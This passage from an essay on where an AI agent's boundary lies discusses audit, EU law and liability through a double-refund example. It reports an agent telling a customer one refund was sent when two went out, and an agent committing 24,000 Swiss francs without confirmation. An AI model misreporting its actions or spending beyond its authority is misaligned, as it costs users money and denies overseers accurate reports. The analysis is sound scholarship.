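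*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* observes that a language-model agent's memory, action selection and connections to sensing and acting lie outside the model, and that these are far more central than a notebook. The argument for including Otto's notebook starts from the fact that he was already an agent before he had it. If the model can't remember or act without its runtime, we first have to show that the two together make an agent, even though the runtime's central role may seem to strengthen the case for including it.

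Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that a language model and its tools make an ordinary agent. They argue that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings and remain recognisably the same over time. Language models make this difficult because they keep no record from one query to the next, can answer the same query differently, can give very different answers after small changes in wording, and receive everything as text. Adding memory doesn't solve these problems, because it only supplies more text. Tools can also be so entangled with an agent's code that it is hard to tell where the agent ends. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) adds that even irrelevant details in a query can disrupt an agent's ability to plan and act consistently.

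People are inconsistent too, but Perrier and Bennett reply that a human being persists however others describe her. A language-model agent depends much more on the description in its prompt. This dependence is a strong objection to treating such a system as the same agent from month to month. It matters less for a single refund, since an agent doesn't have to last long to send a payment. But separating an agent from its tools is difficult even in a process that takes a few seconds.

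### Agency relative to a frame

Perhaps the question of where the agent ends has no single answer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, which they published in February of that year, argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame. A frame consists of four choices:

- **Boundary:** what is inside the system and what is outside. Niels Bohr's example was a person using a stick, which we can treat either as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
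- **Source of action:** which causes we consider when we ask whether an action originated in the system.
- **Goals:** which goals count as meaningful. A rock rolls downhill as if it had the goal of doing so, and a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C behaves as if that were its goal.
- **Adaptation:** which changes in behaviour count. A frozen policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so in one sense it adapts. But it never changes how it responds to a given input, so in another sense it doesn't.

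This view explains how people can agree on everything that happened in the refund case and still disagree about what the agent did. They disagree about whether the runtime is part of the agent.

The main difficulty is how to choose a frame. Abel and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, but they also suggest that we might prefer frames that help predict or explain behaviour. The choice would then depend on a purpose, so it wouldn't be arbitrary. An engineer explaining a duplicate payment needs a boundary that includes the retry code, while a researcher studying how the model plans may not.

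Speed in physics is also relative to a frame, but physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, and they know which quantities stay the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues can't do either for agency because they don't yet have a mathematical definition of an agent's frame. We can still compare the frames step by step in a single case.

### The double refund, step by step

In the table, a step counts as the agent's if it starts inside the agent and helps carry out the agent's task. This is a low standard, since the step doesn't have to be intentional or done for a reason.

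| Step | Model alone | Character | Model with runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction: the company's instructions and the customer's complaint arrive | No | No | No |
| 2. Plan: the model writes that it will refund the customer once | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Tool call: the model writes a request, the runtime sends it, and the first payment goes through | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Timeout: no confirmation arrives within the time limit | No | No | No |
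| 5. Automatic retry: the runtime sends the request again | No | No | Yes |
| 6. Second payment: the service pays the customer again | No | No | Yes, using the service as an instrument |
| 7. Result returned: a confirmation arrives, and the runtime adds it to the prompt without mentioning the retry | No | No | No |
| 8. Report: the model tells the customer that one refund is on its way | Yes | Yes | Yes |

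The candidates differ only on the retry and the second payment, and they differ less on the payment than it seems. Davidson's naval officer sank a ship while trying to summon tea, and the model's one request similarly led to the second payment. So even if the runtime is outside the agent, we can say that the agent unintentionally paid the customer twice by writing that request. The candidates still differ on whether the agent also performed a second action when the runtime sent the request again.

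Counting the runtime as part of the agent doesn't settle that dispute, because much of what happens inside an agent isn't something the agent does. On Butlin's and Räz's accounts, the retry isn't an action, because the system didn't learn it. It is at most something like a reflex of the larger agent.

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) suggests a boundary between the narrow and the wide ones. It treats the text the model is processing at any moment as what is operative in the agent. A stored privacy policy, for example, has no influence until the runtime puts it, or a reference to it, into the prompt. On this view, stored memories belong to the working agent whenever the model reads them, but the retry rule never does. This boundary fits the model's choices well, but it fits the behaviour of the whole system less well, because the retry rule sent a payment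 request without ever appearing in the prompt.

The final report is the agent's under each candidate, but the kind of mistake it contains depends on which candidate is right. If the agent is only the model, it is wrong about something that happened outside it. If the agent includes the runtime, it is wrong about what it did itself, even though its own software handled both requests. The skilled typists Logan and Crump tested were in a similar position, since their fingers slowed after errors that the typists didn't report.

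Small changes to the case produce other disagreements. If the service switched to a different model just before the report, a new virtual instance would write the report. But the character could still be the same, and so could the agent if it includes the runtime.

Suppose instead that the prompt had stated that the runtime repeats unanswered requests. The model could then have asked the payment service to ignore duplicates, or checked for an earlier payment before relying on a retry. If it had relied on the rule to get its request through, the retry would have been part of its plan, just as waking at six is part of the plan of someone who sets an alarm. Buckareff thinks that outside influences undermine agency particularly when the agent isn't knowingly cooperating with them. One sentence in the prompt could therefore make the retry something the model used rather than something that merely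 happened around it, even if we draw the boundary in the same place.

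## Does the answer matter for audit and accountability?

When a robot breaks a glass or a software agent pays a customer twice, somebody has to find out what went wrong and somebody has to bear the cost. An auditor does the first job by examining how the system behaves and what needs fixing. She has to distinguish a bad decision from bad execution, and both from a fault in the runtime, but she can do this without deciding whether the system is an agent.

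### Locating the fault

The glass could have broken in at least three ways. The planner might have chosen a path past the glass although there was a clear one on the other side. The path might have been sensible, but the movement policy might have opened the hand far wider than the handle required. Or the planner and the policy might both have worked well, but the runtime might have given them an old image, so the hand went to where the mug had been.

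Refunds can go wrong in similar ways. A model may misread a complaint and refund a customer who is owed nothing. It may correctly decide to refund £25 but write £250 in the request. Or it may write a correct request that the runtime sends twice.

Each fault needs a different repair. If the decision was bad, engineers can retrain the planner or the model, change its instructions, or have a person approve its choices. If the execution was bad, the robot may need practice on crowded counters, and the refund agent may need a check that the amount in the request matches the amount in the plan. Retraining the model would not prevent the duplicate payment, because the model wrote only one request. An engineer could instead give each refund a unique number so that the payment service ignores repeats.

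The payment service's records would contain two identical requests whether the model or the runtime had repeated the first. To find out which one did, an auditor needs a trace that identifies the component that produced each request, like the step-by-step account of the double refund.

If the trace isn't enough, the auditor can replace one component at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot knocks over a glass in 30 of 100 trials on a crowded counter. When a person writes the subgoals in place of the planner, the robot still knocks it over in 28. When engineers keep the planner but use a movement policy trained on crowded counters, it does so in only 5. The fault is then mostly in the original movement policy. But the faulty component isn't always the best one to change, because a planner that had the robot move the glass aside first might prevent as many accidents at less expense.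 This method doesn't work for a single end-to-end policy, which has no separate planner to replace, so the auditor has to vary the instructions and the scene instead.

### A test from each account

The philosophical accounts of execution suggest different things for her to vary or record.

| Account | What the auditor does | Example of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance (Frankfurt, Buehler) | Pushes the arm or cancels the task in mid-movement, and records which components got new information in time to respond | The hand completes the grasp after the planner has cancelled it |
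| Matching a plan (Shepherd) | Records the plan, then counts successes separately for each kind of change in the surroundings | A high average hides a very low score with a tilted camera |
| Intelligent motor control (Fridland) | Changes the instruction or subgoal and compares the movements | The arm makes the same movement whatever the instruction |
| Acting for reasons (Butlin) | Makes the outcome worthless in a way that training didn't cover | The model pays a refund after the customer has withdrawn her complaint |
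| Practical knowledge (Anscombe) | Compares what the agent reports doing with the trace | The model reports one refund when two went out |

These tests can give conflicting results for the same system. A robot might deliver mugs under every lighting condition, and so do well on Shepherd's test, but keep delivering them to an empty room. For most purposes, the auditor should run several tests and report the results separately.

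Shepherd's test would also reveal the double refund if the auditor varied how quickly the payment service replied. The plan was to pay once, and the system's behaviour would match that plan when confirmations arrived promptly but not when they came late. An auditor who varied only the wording of complaints would miss the problem.

Self-report is the least reliable of these tests, since a model can sincerely describe steps it never took. It is still useful for showing what information the agent had. If the model reports one refund and the trace contains two, the auditor learns that nothing informed the model of the retry, which is a fault an engineer can fix.

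An auditor can use any of these tests without accepting the account it is based on. She can find out that a robot carries on with a task after it has been cancelled, and have somebody fix the fault, without settling whether the robot was guiding its hand.

### Scoring functional intentionality

Another proposal is to measure how much a whole system behaves as if it had intentions. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, introduce a Functional Intentionality Test for this purpose. They define intentionality as a pattern of behaviour and don't claim that a system with a high score is conscious or should count as a legal person. Evaluators give the system 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions:

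- **Purpose (P):** its behaviour serves a stable objective.
- **Foresight (F):** it anticipates later consequences.
- **Volition (V):** it starts things itself instead of only following prompts.
- **Temporal commitment (T):** it persists over time and through interruptions.
- **Coherence (C):** its steps and explanations fit together as means to its ends.

The overall score is the average:

score = (P + F + V + T + C) ÷ 5

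A system that scores below 1 is at level 0. Levels 1, 2 and 3 start at scores of 1, 2 and 3, and level 4 starts at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a system that drafts contracts for a lawyer, revises them unprompted and suggests negotiating positions. They score it at about 3.0, which is level 3, and recommend that the lawyer approve key clauses and that the system have less freedom to change terms on its own.

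They argue that developers can control these scores, because memory, depth of planning and freedom to use tools are design choices. A developer worried about a system's persistence, for example, could limit what it remembers between sessions. This is practical, but the test is so far only a proposal. Nobody has yet shown that different evaluators would give the same scores, and a system might behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

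Averaging also hides the differences that matter for repairs. A system that scores 3 on every dimension averages 3.0, and so does one that scores 3 for purpose, 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else. The second seems much more dangerous, because it is persistent and starts things by itself without anticipating the consequences. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend safeguards based on the separate dimensions in such cases.

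The test is also limited for questions about execution because it measures organised pursuit of a goal. A robot could score well on purpose and foresight and still handle objects clumsily. Evaluators may also credit the wrong component. If they saw the refund agent repeat a request after a delay, they might award points for persistence, even though an engineer's rule produced the second request and the model had done nothing since the first.

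### What the AI Act requires in a log

The EU AI Act will require some developers to keep the kind of record an auditor needs. Under *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), high-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and supervise it in use. The article specifies exact contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record when each use began and ended, which database was checked, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

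The Article 12 duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, has it start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I. Annex III doesn't list paying refunds, so the refund agent would probably never come under Article 12.

The mug robot would probably come under the EU's machinery rules. The July regulation moves machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly, and requires the European Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028. These will cover only high-risk AI, such as safety components. According to the regulation's preamble, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it serves only convenience or automation. So the software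 that keeps the robot's arm away from people might need a log, but the policy that fetches mugs might not, even if that policy broke the glass.

Article 12 also doesn't state that a log must distinguish a request the model wrote from one the runtime repeated. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more broadly that lists of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do or check something, and such lists may not show that confusion.

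### Action, blame and payment

"Who is responsible?" can mean whose action it was, who is to blame, or who must pay for the damage or repair it, and these questions can have three different answers. If a two-year-old throws a cup through a neighbour's window, the throw is her action, but few people would blame her for it, and her parents may pay for the window even if they were watching her as carefully as anyone could.

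| Event | Whose action was it? | Who might be to blame? | Who pays or repairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot knocks over a glass while fetching a mug | Plausibly the robot's | The developer, if it never tested the robot on crowded counters; possibly nobody | The manufacturer, if the robot was defective; otherwise usually the owner |
| A remote operator moves the robot's hand into the glass | The operator's | The operator, if careless | The operator or the operator's employer |
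| The runtime pays a customer twice | The agent's only if the runtime is part of it, and perhaps not even then | Whoever wrote or approved the retry rule without considering late confirmations | The company bears the loss at first, and may ask the customer or its software supplier for the money |

Who is to blame often doesn't depend on whether the agent itself acted. Somebody wrote a rule that could pay people twice, whether or not the second payment was the agent's action. Who should pay for the error depends even less on whose action it was.

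### Liability without an agent

Product liability law is the clearest example. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. She doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or show whose action caused the damage.

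The robot's owner might not have to identify the component that failed. The manufacturer is liable for defective components that it built into the robot, whether the defect is in the planner, the movement policy or a motor. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the owner may only need to show that a defect likely existed and likely caused the damage. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

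The directive has its own boundaries, which depend on who supplied and controlled what. One test is whether a component was within the manufacturer's control, which can depend on whether the manufacturer can supply software updates. The maker of a component can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the design of the whole product. A court could therefore treat the runtime as part of the product without deciding whether it was part of the agent.

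The directive doesn't cover the double refund because it compensates only people, not companies, and only for injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. The company would have to rely on its contracts and on national law.

Member states have to write the directive into national law, and some have been slow to do so. The law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, though its government expected to meet the deadline. Britain may also extend strict product liability to software and AI. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission opened a consultation on this in October.

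Courts have also held companies to what their software tells customers, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death when a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Employees later told him that he couldn't.

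Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Low's (2024) message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, highlights the paragraph in which the tribunal rejects this idea, calling the argument "a remarkable submission" and the chatbot "just a part" of the airline's website. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation (Mondaq, *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*).

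The tribunal didn't need a theory of agency to reach this result, because Air Canada would have been responsible for the chatbot whether it was an agent representing the airline or part of the airline's website.

People, too, are accountable for clumsy execution they didn't intend. A guest who knocks over a glass while reaching for a mug will usually apologise and offer to replace it. If the matter went to court, the judge would ask whether she had been careful enough, not whether she had meant to move her hand that way.

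However, this comparison also counts against the view that ownership makes no difference to accountability. If another guest had shoved her arm into the glass, she would owe nobody an apology. We hold her to account for the clumsy movement partly because it was hers. For the robot, the law can usually replace this condition with a causal one. If a guest shoved the robot's arm, the manufacturer would not have to pay, because the shove, not a defect, caused the damage.

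### The responsibility gap

The case for taking ownership seriously is stronger when people want to know who is to blame. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody is responsible for some of the harms they cause. We normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she could predict and control it. But a learning machine's behaviour depends partly on its experience, so its makers and operators may be unable to do either, and the machine itself is not a suitable target of blame.

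This gap is widest for learned execution. Nobody chose the exact movement of the robot's hand, and the developers may not have been able to predict it. The automatic retry leaves hardly any gap, because an engineer wrote the rule and could have considered late confirmations. So it is easiest to find a responsible person for the output that is least plausibly the agent's own. This would give a developer who wanted to avoid blame an incentive to replace written rules with learned behaviour.

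One way to close the gap is to stop requiring fault. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person who sets up an agent can owe others an explanation of what it does even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Its example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would lose the benefit of having the agent if she reviewed each one, but she can set rules and limits in advance, specify when the agent must consult her, and revise these instructions after inspecting what it did.

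Baum and colleagues draw on a theory that sets two conditions for meaningful human control. The system's behaviour must change with the relevant people's reasons, and at least one person involved must understand the system and be in a suitable position to take responsibility for it. The first condition covers immediate reasons, such as a reason to brake now, and more distant ones, such as a plan to get home safely. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to immediate reasons but fail to respond to more distant ones.

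The mug robot could fail in the same way. Its hand might track every change in the handle's position without adjusting for the owner's wish to keep her glasses intact. An auditor who tested only the hand's accuracy would rate its execution excellent. A person's control over the robot therefore depends on whether her broader aims influence the lower layers, which is close to the condition for an agent's control over its own body in accounts of guidance.

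### Laws that ask what the agent did

Some legal tests depend on what somebody intended or knew. Chiappetta and Mahari point out that when an AI system causes harm through a long series of its own steps, the developer may have lacked the required mental state, the user may have been too far from the decisions, and the system can't bear legal duties.

LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses a possible solution it calls the Fictive Approach, in which a court would ask whether a human who performed the same series of actions as the AI would have broken the law. LawAI prefers to give AI agents actual duties, mainly because the agents may think and act so differently from people that the comparison would be difficult.

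Before making the comparison, somebody also has to decide which actions the AI performed, and where they draw the agent's boundary could change the legal result. If a human clerk paid a customer twice and then wrote to her that only one refund was on its way, we might suspect him of lying. Suppose an AI system did the same. If the agent is only the language model, the comparable clerk sent one payment and reported it honestly. If the agent includes the runtime, the clerk sent two, and the court has to decide whether he knew about the second.

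Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to allocate liability without looking for the AI's mental states. His main evidence is the log of the interaction, and he distinguishes three kinds of case:

- **Pure tool use.** The person controls each step, as with a calculator, and ordinary product law applies.
- **Collaborative planning.** Either the person sets a goal and the AI chooses the means, or the AI recommends something and the person carries it out. The first resembles hiring an independent contractor and the second resembles relying on a professional adviser.
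- **Autonomous drift.** The AI replaces the person's goal with another. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons his duties to pursue business of his own, for which his employer isn't liable. The developer would be strictly liable instead.

Yao discusses a reported case in which a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao classifies this as collaborative planning, because the sponsorship was still a means to the man's goal. But a request for meetings shouldn't authorise such a large commitment, so the developer or deployer may be liable if the system had no spending limit and didn't ask for confirmation.

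To classify a harmful step, courts would use the log to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step? Was the step within the system's permissions? Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by being irreversible or affecting someone else?

For the second refund, the first two answers are yes, since the company wanted complaints resolved and the retry was the same tool call as the first request. The third depends on whether permission to pay a refund includes permission to try again, and the fourth is probably yes. So the payment would be an unauthorised means to an authorised goal, and liability would depend on who controlled the means. Yao's method gives this answer whether or not the retry was the agent's own action.

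It works less well for an end-to-end robot policy, whose log may contain no stated subgoals. The second question would then have no clear answer, and a court might mistake a clumsy reach for a change of goal. Yao would count the lack of a proper log against whoever controlled the logging, but a developer can log everything an end-to-end policy does and still have no subgoals to show. A court would need experiments like the auditor's, in which somebody changes the instruction and checks whether the movement changes too.

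Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers. Under it, a reasonable agent would ask for confirmation before high-risk steps, disclose how certain it was and what its sources were, regularly check its actions against the user's goals, and keep records that nobody could secretly alter. Yao explains that a California law, AB 316, already prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves simply by arguing that it acted autonomously.

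A legislature could go further and make developers liable for any harm that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties. Under such a law, it could matter whether execution belongs to the model. If the law defined "the model's actions" as only what the language model wrote, a developer might argue that the second payment was the runtime's action. The legislature could prevent this argument by defining the term to cover the whole system, without deciding where an agent really ends.

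### How people assign causes

Judges and juries also bring their own sense of who caused what. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report five experiments on how people judge causation and blame, with 50 British and American participants in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a short story in which hacked bank accounts led to financial losses, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the outcome and deserved blame.

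In the second experiment, different groups read versions in which the person or the AI chose the goal and the means:

| Who chose what | Causality: person | Causality: AI | Blame: person | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The person told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

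Ratings of the AI rose when it chose the means, but didn't rise further when it also chose the goal. This counts against the idea that an outcome is somebody's doing only if they chose the goal. But the person orders a crime in one of the first two versions and makes an innocent request in the other, so some of the difference in ratings between them may reflect the person's wrongdoing rather than the AI's freedom to choose.

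The third experiment swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to make money by hacking banks and the person did it, participants rated the person's causality above 80 and the AI's below 60. In this story, participants saw the human as the main cause whether the human gave the order or carried it out. They seem to have treated an AI that follows orders more like an instrument, and a person who follows orders as someone who could have refused.

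When the fourth experiment added a developer who had neglected or ignored safety tests, participants rated the developer as a major cause too. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. People therefore don't seem to accept a responsibility gap in practice, since they hold developers to account even when they see the AI as an important cause.

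The fifth experiment is closest to the refund case. In its story, the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the steps and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. When the person had made only an innocent request, participants rated the tool 78 for causality and the model 69. The person's rating was 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI.

The person made the same request in both stories, but describing the AI as two parts seems to have halved her share. However, the two groups were recruited separately, and the second was older on average. A lawyer for a company that uses AI might gain from describing the model and its runtime as separate actors, which is a good reason not to use such impressions to decide whose action something was. Carro and Lagnado set out to describe how people judge, not how they should, so they don't use the impressions that way. Their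 stories also concern deliberate theft, so we can't infer from them how people would judge a clumsy hand.

### Can a reinforcement learner be to blame?

Participants were willing to give an AI more than 70 points out of 100 for blame. Sripada argues in a 2026 talk that if an AI is built on reinforcement learning, it can't be morally responsible for anything. His argument runs roughly as follows:

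1. A reinforcement learner's reward function determines what it seeks for its own sake, and designers or biology set this function in advance.
2. If the agent knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it does what the reward function favours. An agent that gets rewards for cheese but not for grapes may choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but not knowingly and competently.
3. The agent can't learn a different reward function, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns.
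4. So an agent with a bad reward function can't knowingly and competently do good things instead, and can't learn to aim at them.
5. Intuitively, such an agent isn't responsible for the bad things it does.

Sripada considers several ways to escape this conclusion. A larger, more complicated world would give the agent more options but not different aims. Randomness would make it less predictable without giving it more control. If it could choose among reward functions, it would need a higher-level reward function to choose by, which somebody would have set in advance. Designers could reward it for doing whatever morality requires, but they could equally have rewarded it for doing whatever serves its selfish interests, and then no moral argument would move it.

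Another possible reply is that agents with different reward functions might eventually reach the same aims, just as people who start with different opinions can reach the same conclusion if they get enough evidence. Sripada answers that opinions correspond to an agent's estimates of value, which also change with learning. The reward function corresponds instead to the standard of accuracy by which we judge opinions, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

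The first premise is doubtful for many deployed systems. Once developers freeze a policy, it no longer learns from rewards, and what it pursues may not be what the reward specified. A robot rewarded for grasping mugs in kitchens where every mug was red may have learned to seek red things. It could then competently pick up a red bowl, although the reward function favoured mugs. Sripada could reply that the robot didn't choose to seek red things either. But this reply relies on the idea that agents must be responsible for their aims before they can be responsible for their actions, which comes from Galen Strawson's older argument against moral responsibility. Sripada wants his own argument to work without that idea.

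He also qualifies the third premise by allowing that experience can change what an agent finds rewarding. Someone who enjoys athletic displays and the company of his father and friends, for example, may come to care about the Detroit Lions. Only the basis of such attachments is fixed, so a bad starting point needn't trap an agent. A selfish person who enjoys company might come to care about her friends' welfare for its own sake. The argument would therefore apply only to an agent whose basis ruled out every good attachment.

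The last step depends on the premise that a responsible agent must have been able to choose better. Fischer and Ravizza would reject this, because they require only that an action come from the agent's own reasons-responsive mechanism. The argument also covers only bad actions by agents with bad reward functions, but its conclusion is about everything reinforcement learners do. An agent with a good reward function may be unable to knowingly choose something bad, but it is less obvious that its good actions therefore deserve no praise.

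Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns only blame. An agent that goes for cheese because it was built to seek cheese is still doing something, just as the two-year-old was when she threw the cup. Sripada adds that whether people are also reinforcement learners is an open empirical question. If they are, the engineer who wrote the retry rule is no more to blame than the robot, but the company could still require her to fix it.
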